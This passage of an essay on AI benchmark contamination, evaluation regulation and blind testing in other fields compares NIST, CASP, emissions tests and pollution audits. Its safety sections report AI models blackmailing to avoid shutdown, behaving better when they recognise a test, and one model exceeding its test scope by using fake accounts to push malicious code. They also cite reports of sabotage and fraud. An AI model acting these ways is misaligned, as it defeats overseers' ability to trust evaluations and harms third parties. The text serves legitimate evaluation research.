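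The Code also requires evaluations to have internal and external validity. In research methods, a result has internal validity if it is sound for the test itself, which contamination would undermine, and external validity if it holds elsewhere. Evaluators must also test the model as people are expected to use it, including with the same tools. These rules come closest to requiring tests that differ from the training data, but a developer could train a model on realistic tasks and then pass a realistic test of the same kind.

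SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could use only its own familiar tests and still comply, as long as it reported this.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the White House Accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditor's job is to assess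 whether the controls work, which it could do without giving a model any new questions. An auditor that a company hires and pays is also not strictly independent.

### When a benchmark can replace an outside evaluation

One of the Code's two exceptions to outside evaluation is for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. These developers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

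The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to happen, and the developer must not know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences.

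This reverses the usual incentive, because the developer now benefits from a low score. Contamination could hurt the developer by raising the score, while a saturated or narrow benchmark could help by missing new abilities. Suppose both models score 88% on a multiple-choice biology exam, but only the new one can work out from photographs and notes why a laboratory experiment failed. The exam shows no increase in risk. The developer would lose the exemption if it knew about the new skill, but it is unlikely to discover the skill without a different kind of test. The Code tells developers to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error, which helps with noisy scores but doesn't reveal abilities that the exam leaves out.

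### Why familiar tests suit regulators

Officials have stated some of their reasons. The Code's opening recitals recommend sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure for efficiency, say that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and call for simpler compliance for small companies. The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator implies that the drafters expected a shortage of evaluators. In the United States, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. President Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino reports. These reasons support light or shared requirements but don't directly defend testing on data close to the training data.

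Evaluators are short of staff, and GDPval requires 2,400 hours of expert review per model. An evaluator with 20 business days would need 15 experts working full time on this one test, while a multiple-choice exam would need no expert reviewers.

Regulators have partly stated their wish for legal certainty. The Code aims, among other things, to guide developers on how to demonstrate compliance and to help the EU's AI Office check it, although following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. European standards bodies are also working on the Act's data requirements, which James Davenport, who convenes one of their working groups, presented in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). A standard has to describe a method that many companies can repeat, and a benchmark with published questions easily provides one. It is only an inference, though, that the wish for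 certainty leads regulators to accept familiar tests. A standard could just as well specify how an evaluator should draw fresh questions.

Two other reasons are entirely inferred. Regulators need to compare companies, and a new test has no earlier scores to compare with. A new test is also harder to defend. If a regulator blocks a model because of its result on a new test of dangerous laboratory skills, the developer can object that the questions are faulty, that no rival has taken the test and that the pass mark is arbitrary. The first objection would often have some merit, given that OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. Researchers have usually argued about these points already for a well-known benchmark, so a cautious regulator might choose it even if it believed the new test was better.

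### Access on the developer's terms

Evaluators also need access that developers can often refuse. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government review of advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it calls for a month of voluntary access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Because companies can decline the review, officials have a reason to avoid tests that companies would consider unfair, though this too is an inference. A month is also little time to write an original test and check it for faults.

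The evaluation group METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could redact any of this data from the published report, and METR could disclose whether it had. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

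That is a reasonable commercial concern, and the right to disclose redactions means readers can learn that something is missing. But they still have to take much of the argument on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

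### Why the problem is sharper for safety

A buyer who chooses a coding assistant because it did well on a familiar test will discover its weaknesses at work and can switch to another. But safety evaluators often look for behaviour that is rare and could do serious damage the first time it happens, so they can't wait for use to reveal what the test missed.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 scenarios of a safety test. If its true rate of misbehaviour were p, the chance of 500 clean results would be

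(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰.

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave about 6,000 times a day. Like any sampling margin, this limit applies only to scenarios generated by the same process as the test scenarios.

Anthropic's researchers found that such results can fail to carry over. Their test of "agentic misalignment" puts a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave better.

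Anthropic first trained a model on scenarios much like those in the test. CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026) reports that examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misalignment from 22% to 15%, and examples that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. However, training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate audits of the models' behaviour.

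The researchers then trained a model on "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model offers guidance. This data clearly differed from the test, which places the model itself in the dilemma. Three million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) of advice produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. The model trained on advice also did better on an automated audit of other kinds of behaviour.

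Two models with nearly the same score on the blackmail test could therefore have learned different things, and an outsider who saw only the scores could not tell them apart. For the model trained on similar scenarios, the test was close to a same-distribution test, so a good score showed mainly that the training had worked on such scenarios. For the model trained on advice, the test was farther from the training, so the same score was better evidence of good behaviour in general.

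Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on material unrelated to the test, including documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced misalignment from 65% to 19%. They see the same pattern in released models. Training on artificial test-like scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

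CalcSnippets reports that newer Claude models have a perfect score on the original test, so it can no longer tell them apart. Researchers have moved on to other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### METR's doubts about a favourable result

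In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It relied partly on experience with its earlier models and partly on its own assessment of the new ones. It acknowledged that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier experience a poor guide.

METR's evaluators examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was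 weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

If METR is right, the favourable conclusion will become less secure as models improve, even if every score stays the same. A weak model is safe even if its alignment tests are poor, but a more capable one is safe only if it also behaves well in situations the tests don't cover.

METR's review of Anthropic's internal report was fairly light, and METR ran no tests of its own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's criticism is more credible because METR published it under those terms, though it expects different terms in future.

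### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can also mislead if the model detects it, much as some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of being aware that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's August report also listed as a limitation that this awareness might be more common than the company believed.

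A newer model can seem safer than an older one just because it recognises more tests. Suppose both models misbehave in 20% of the situations they take to be real and never when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises half of the test scenarios, it will misbehave in 10% of all the scenarios. If the newer one recognises 90%, it will misbehave in only 2%. The newer model's measured rate is a fifth of the older one's, but both will misbehave equally often in real use.

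Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree over a real case of this kind. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In follow-up tests, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated.

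Running the same test more times could not settle this, because the rate would be low under either explanation. Evaluators would need scenarios that a model can't distinguish from real work. Familiar scenarios are probably the least suitable, since published descriptions of them may be in the training data.

### Standard tests as a minimum

Defenders of the current rules can reply that standard tests are only a minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice, and nothing in the Code prevents an evaluator from doing more. Familiar safety tests are also useful because failing one is informative. If a model still resorts to blackmail in a scenario that its developer has trained it to handle, evaluators can tell that something is wrong without a more unusual test.

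Evaluators learn much less from a pass than from a failure, so the reply holds only if other tests follow. The Code's exemption weakens the reply, because a developer can use a result on a simple benchmark to help avoid the outside evaluation.

The reply is stronger where governments run their own tests. AISI reported in May 2024 that models had done about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions written by experts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included private benchmarks, built with universities and other agencies, in its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But developers can still train on similar questions, as they can with any hidden test set.

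AISI's test of Mythos 5 shows how much an outside test can add. It was designed to measure hacking ability but also revealed misconduct, partly because AISI had given the model real internet access. That access also let the model affect people outside the test. AISI no longer provides it as standard, which makes its tests safer but less like the conditions in which many agents work.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how far a government institute's test questions are from a model's training data, or whether the questions are any good. The White House has kept even its framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. In September 2026 a coalition of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to release it, in a letter published by ARI (2026). Officials could describe how they choose tests, and how those tests differ from what developers are likely to have trained on, without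 publishing the questions.

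## Independent blind testing in other fields

A tester can publish its rules and still keep its questions secret, as NIST has done for years with face recognition software. Since 1994, biologists have compared predicted protein structures with experimental results that had not yet been published. European regulators require cars to be tested on open roads as well as in the laboratory, and the Indian state of Gujarat randomly assigns pollution auditors to factories. Companies and researchers have less control over these tests than AI developers have over most benchmarks, but the tests can still be close to what the companies and researchers prepared for.

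### Face recognition software at NIST

NIST, which also ran the early speech evaluations, doesn't give developers its test photographs. A developer adapts its program to a published interface, runs it through a validation package and sends it to NIST, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. NIST then runs the program itself. For its 2006 test, NIST used "sequestered" photographs that the government supplied and no developer had seen. Developers could enter NIST's 2017 challenge for free, so the US government paid for it.

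In most of these tests, a developer can submit only one program every four months. NIST says this limit is meant to slow developers' tuning of their programs to the test data and to save computing resources. NIST also publishes results quickly, so a developer can't easily collect many private scores and release only the best, as is possible on Arena.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) used NIST's photographs to compare error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth, since an average score hides differences between groups. NIST reports that they tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

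Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. The largest differences were in false positives, where the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. In one-to-one matching, as at a passport gate, these errors were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. If a gate wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 white travellers who present someone else's passport, and the rate is 30 times as high for another group, it wrongly accepts about 1 in 333 travellers from that group who do the same.

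The researchers also searched an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) notes that false positives were more common for African American women and that these errors could lead to false accusations.

NIST called the study the first of its kind, and developers had not published comparable figures for their own products. Outside researchers had already found similar gaps in a related technology, commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Keeping the test photographs secret would not have been enough to reveal the differences NIST found, because NIST also needed to know who was in each photograph and to have enough photographs from each group to measure rare errors.

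The software industry read the results more favourably. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that demographic differences in false positives were undetectable in search algorithms from six suppliers. Most other products could still have large differences. Price also reports that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate. A police force usually runs only one algorithm, so it needs the result for that algorithm. NIST's summary, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), makes the same point.

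NIST doesn't know what each developer trained on, and a developer may have used many photographs that look like mugshots or visa pictures, so the hidden test data may not be out of distribution. Some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces in one-to-one matching, which suggests that distance from the training data matters. Differences in training data are a plausible explanation, but the study didn't investigate causes.

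NIST's results now affect sales. Biometric Update reports that a NIST evaluation is expected or required for many public and private contracts, and vendors advertise their rankings. Accuracy has also improved. Machine Design reports that programs became 20 times better at searching a database, based on an evaluation of 127 algorithms, which repeated a test from 2010 and 2014. The spread of neural networks probably explains most of that gain, and NIST contributed by measuring it on the same terms for every developer.

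Many entries are prototypes, and a score doesn't cover the cameras, lighting or staff at a particular airport. The testing also depends on one agency, which has paused its face tests at least once for a system upgrade, according to a headline in Biometric Update.

Language models would be harder to test this way. A face recognition developer can hand over its whole program, but most leading language models run on their developers' servers, so the tester has to send its questions to the company. Face recognition also has one main task with a known answer, and governments collect labelled photographs for it when they issue visas. They have no comparable collection of school supply orders with agreed solutions.

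### Protein structures that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take years. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested computer predictions of these shapes every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just measured or expect to measure soon. The organisers give teams only the amino-acid sequences, and the teams send in their predictions before the laboratories publish the structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without seeing the teams' names.

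The US National Institutes of Health has been one of CASP's main funders. The test items cost the organisers little, because laboratories measure the structures for their own research. Unlike NIST, CASP doesn't need to run the teams' programs itself. The answers aren't public, so teams can use any software and any public data.

CASP's main score, the global distance test, is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

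where each P is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of the measured one (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If 60% are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 83.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, reached a median score of about 92, and about 87 on the hardest targets. For years before 2018, the best teams had scored at most about 40 on the hardest targets. Researchers accepted the result quickly, partly because AlphaFold could not have memorised structures that nobody had published. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, used its prediction to solve a structure that his laboratory had been unable to solve for about ten years. In 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

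A CASP target can still closely resemble a protein whose structure is already public. The organisers therefore separate targets that have a known relative from those that don't, which gives a rough measure of distance from the training data.

In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues published Runs N' Poses, a benchmark for a related problem, predicting how a small molecule such as a drug sits in a protein. It uses a finer scale, reporting how similar each protein–molecule pair is to structures in the training data. The benchmark has 2,600 pairs, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). Škrinjar and colleagues found that every method they tested was less accurate on pairs less similar to the training data.

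Newer models show the same weakness. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four of them on 90 small molecules from the least familiar group (similarity scores below 20). AlphaFold 3 placed 26 of them correctly (29%), ESMFold2 25, Protenix 19 and OpenDDE 14. *Pearl* (2025) reports a 74.4% success rate for AlphaFold 3 on the whole benchmark. Some of the 45-point difference comes from *Pearl*'s more generous scoring, which counted the best of five predictions, while the other study used the one with the highest confidence score. With only 90 molecules, AlphaFold 3's 29% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the test can't show whether it is more accurate than ESMFold2.

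*PoseBusters* (2023) compared learned methods with older programs that weren't trained on the same collection of structures. It sorted the test proteins into three groups by their similarity to that collection. The learned methods did worse on the less familiar proteins, while the older programs seemed to do about equally well on all three groups. If unfamiliar proteins were simply harder to predict, the older programs should have done worse on them too. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) found that newer learned methods generally beat the older ones but still had trouble with new kinds of binding.

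Runs N' Poses is less secure than CASP because its answers are already public. It relies on structures released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021, but laboratories had deposited some of them in the public database by that date. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed the 584 affected pairs, more than a fifth of the benchmark. The paper also left out the model Boltz-2, whose training data extend past the cutoff. As new models train on more recent data, more of the benchmark will become unusable, whereas CASP uses new proteins every two years.

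CASP works because a laboratory eventually measures the right answer, independently of the teams' predictions. Most tasks people give to language models have no measured answer that will be published later. CASP also measures exactly what biologists want, so preparing for it means learning to do the job, which is less true of a multiple-choice exam.

### Cars tuned to a laboratory cycle

Until 2017, European regulators measured a new car's fuel use and emissions on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds that a car followed on rollers in a laboratory. The cycle was public, and officials had last amended it in the 1990s. Manufacturers paid for the tests, and a national authority approved the results. In 2009 the EU added mandatory limits on average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions, with penalties for exceeding them, so a low test result became worth much more to manufacturers.

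Official figures then improved about three times as fast as before, but real-world emissions did not improve as much as the official figures. For the *From Laboratory to Road* series from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) collected fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The records came from drivers' logs, company fuel cards, motoring magazines and other sources. On average, new cars' real-world CO₂ emissions were 8% above the official figures in 2001 and 39% above them in 2017.

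Official emissions fell 30%, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Adding the gap to each figure gives about 184 and 165 grams, a drop of only 10%. The 2017 gap cost the average buyer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel.

Drivers who log their fuel use may not be typical, but the gap grew in every source. Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth to manufacturers optimising cars for the test and using loopholes in its rules. For example, manufacturers supplied the values for air and tyre drag that technicians used to set the rollers' resistance, and independent testers measured higher values. The rules also allowed tolerances that manufacturers could use in their favour. Equipment that stays off during the test, such as air conditioning, also contributed. The gap jumped when manufacturers introduced new model generations, which is easier to explain by changes in the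 cars than by changes in driving.

Much of this was lawful, unlike Volkswagen's conduct. In September 2015 US regulators accused the company of programming diesel cars to recognise an official test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the official laboratory test would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, had found by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

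A high emissions reading on the road doesn't by itself show whether a manufacturer broke the law. Several manufacturers used software that reduced pollution controls in cold weather, and said this protected the engine. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that such software can be illegal.

Even a different laboratory cycle could reveal that cars had been tuned to the old one. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* tested cars on the official cycle and then on a more realistic one. The NOx limit was 0.08 grams per kilometre.

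| Pollution control | Cars | Official cycle (g/km) | More realistic cycle (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation only | 8 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| NOx trap | 40 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Chemical reduction of NOx | 25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Cars with NOx traps had the lowest average NOx emissions on the official cycle and the highest on the other cycle, so the familiar test produced the wrong ranking as well as the wrong emission levels.

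The EU then began to phase in on-road NOx tests with portable equipment. From September 2017, new car models could emit up to 2.1 times the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The multiple was to fall to 1.5, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020 (ICCT, 2016). ICCT's *New Real-Driving Emissions regulation* warned that real emissions could still be three or more times the limit, and recommended spot checks on randomly selected cars and tests under a wider range of driving conditions.

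The results were better than that warning suggested. Europe's car manufacturers' association announced that 270 new diesel types emitted well below the on-road threshold, according to Autocar Professional's *Modern diesels emit low pollutant emissions on road* (2018). The association had an interest in reporting this, but researchers at TU Dresden (2025) reached a similar conclusion from roadside measurements across Europe between 2013 and 2023. They credit on-road testing with bringing diesel NOx emissions into line with the rules. Before then, emissions from new diesels had sometimes risen as the limits tightened.

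On-road tests also cover a limited range of driving conditions, and cars can pollute more outside that range. The campaign group DUH's *Factsheet* (2020) cites European Commission tests in which three newer diesels emitted 189 to 338 milligrams per kilometre when drivers accelerated harder than the test rules allow. Three cars are too few to show what is typical, but the result is a reason to vary the test conditions.

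From 2017, the EU brought in a more realistic laboratory test cycle for cars' CO₂ emissions. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports a 37% gap between official and real-world values under the old cycle, for cars registered in 2016. For cars registered between 2021 and 2023, drivers' logs show a gap of about 11% to 12%. Fuel meters, which new cars must now carry, show a larger gap that grew slightly from 18% to 19%. By either measure, the new cycle is clearly a better guide than the old one.

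Plug-in hybrids did much worse, emitting about five times their official figure in 2023. The main cause was an assumption that people would drive them on electricity far more than they do. Even an accurate measurement of the car will mislead if the test is based on wrong assumptions about how people drive it.

There is also no single correct test of ordinary driving. Tietge and colleagues report that when the Spanish website km77.com lowered the top speed in its road test and began driving in heavier traffic, the average gap for the cars it tested both ways fell by 18 percentage points.

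Regulators can now check the official figures against the meters. The European Commission has until 31 December 2026 to publish a method for using real-world data to adjust manufacturers' CO₂ figures from 2030, according to the European Environment Agency (EEA, 2024). Language models have no equivalent meter, because a log of their use records their answers but not whether those answers were right. Training on a benchmark's task is also easier to defend than lawfully tuning a car for its test, because practice on bug fixes may make a model better at fixing bugs, whereas a favourable setting for the rollers saves the driver no fuel.

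### Pollution auditors assigned by lot

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

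*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool they had raised for the study. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

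In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched these spot checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment was still 45,000, so the regulator could reward accuracy without spending more.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges made the same checks at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit.

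| Plants | According to spot checks | According to auditors | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their own auditor | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 |
| Had an auditor assigned by lot | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. At plants under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of those readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the spot checks. Another 59% of the spot checks were over the limit.

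Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned. This is good evidence that the incentives made the difference rather than a better choice of auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit didn't rise significantly. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings, which the researchers had reason to think were genuine. It fell to 0.11 when they capped the top 1% of readings.

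The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. For most of the other plants, honest reports therefore added little risk of penalties.

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers had no comparison group without it. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300.

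Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, J-PAL reports. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment in national audit rules. However, another clause mentions audits that the audited company assigns, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. The ministry was still choosing an agency to run the scheme in late December 2025.

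Random assignment made the auditors more honest but didn't make the test less familiar. The auditors measured the same pollutants against the same limits, and they still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. An AI evaluator assigned by lot could likewise honestly report a model's score on questions the developer had prepared it for. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms and standard ways to measure pollution, whereas few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and they don't agree on what to measure.

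### What the cases have in common

In all four fields, somebody can check a result against a fact that the tested party doesn't control: who is in a photograph, how a protein folds, or what comes out of an exhaust pipe or a chimney. Most of the testers also don't lose business for reporting a bad result. Gujarat's auditors did face that risk under the old system, and it remains to some extent in European car approval, where manufacturers still pay for much of the testing. Fuel meters and roadside measurements are valuable there because they don't depend on which laboratory the manufacturer chooses.

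The fields differ in what they keep from the people being tested.

| Test | What the tested party can't see or choose | How it differs from what they prepared for | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | The photographs | Not necessarily at all | Lost contracts |
| CASP | The measured structures | Some targets have no known relative | Reputation |
| On-road emissions tests | The exact traffic and conditions | Wider range of driving, within set limits | No approval to sell the car |
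| Gujarat's audit trial | The auditor and the spot checks | Same pollutants and limits | Fines or closure |

Not every field needed secrecy. Gujarat's factories knew exactly what the auditors would measure, and carmakers know the rules of the road test. Testing did not always have to be compulsory either. Developers and research teams enter the NIST tests and CASP voluntarily because buyers ask for NIST results and biologists trust CASP's. Factories and carmakers had no such reason to seek out a stricter test, so the law had to require one.

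In every case, researchers had to examine separately how much the test differed from the preparation for it. NIST's tests on secret photographs showed large differences between groups only when researchers reported each group's results separately, and Runs N' Poses showed the same for unfamiliar molecules. In both cases, the average over the whole test was much better than the results for the people or molecules on which the software did worst.

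## Hidden and refreshed tests for AI models

Some builders of AI benchmarks already keep their questions secret, as NIST does, or keep replacing them, as CASP does. Both steps protect a test from contamination, but most of the hidden or new questions are still of a kind that developers can practise.

### How the tests work

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve without special training. In the first two versions, a few examples show how to turn one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The foundation publishes some tasks and keeps two sets hidden. It tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the developers' servers. It keeps the private set for a contest in which entrants submit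 programs that run offline.

Other builders hide only part of a benchmark. OpenAI cannot see 20 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. SWE-Bench Pro published 731 tasks and held back others, including some from companies' private code. AILuminate, a test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons publishes practice requests and hides another set that covers the same kinds of hazard.

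Refreshed tests use recent questions rather than secret ones. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training cutoff. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions with new ones based on recent material, such as mathematics contests and news articles. Testers have to rerun older models on each new set, because a model that scored 70% in March and one that scored 75% in June may have been tested on questions of different difficulty.

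*PHYRD* (2026), a refreshed physics test, also varies how far its problems are from published work. In 63 problems, a model has to derive a published result. Each of the other 43 specifies a change to the theoretical conditions, and the model has to work out what follows.

Two other tests use original work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked physicists for 50 research calculations with unpublished answers.

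| Test | What makes the questions new | Distance from what a developer can practise on |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath holdout | OpenAI can't see them | New item of the same task and format |
| SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks | The builders hide them | New item of the same task and format |
| AILuminate | MLCommons hides them | New item of the same task and format |
| LiveBench and LiveCodeBench | They are recent | New item of the same task and format |
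| TheoPhysEval | The answers were unpublished | New item, often a changed version of a published calculation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize hides the games | New task at launch, but a new item for a developer that trains on the public games |
| Remote Labor Index | They come from freelance work | New setting of use |

### Hidden but familiar

In ARC-AGI-2, the hidden set is very similar to the public one. ARC Prize accepts an outside team's score only if the team's results on the public and semi-private tasks are within three percentage points of each other. This is a sensible check, since a team that had memorised the public answers would do much better on the public tasks. But it works only because the two sets are so alike, which also makes the public tasks good practice for the hidden ones. For a model trained on the public tasks, the hidden set is close to a same-distribution test.

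At least one commercial model seems to have had such practice. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that a model matched numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not include the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen any hidden puzzle.

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for. One prize-winning entrant told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Software written for a known game can still greatly raise a model's score on that game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with hand-built software, at a time when every leading model scored below 1% on the official test.

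As developers see more of a new test, it also gets closer to their models' training data. To counter this, ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### Whether hiding questions delays saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and hidden benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation.

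Only four of the 60 benchmarks were hidden, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. If hiding the questions halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four hidden benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and the two groups would look much the same. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that could have been luck, since a random four of the 60 would include no saturated benchmark about 6% of the time.

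The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers measured saturation. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

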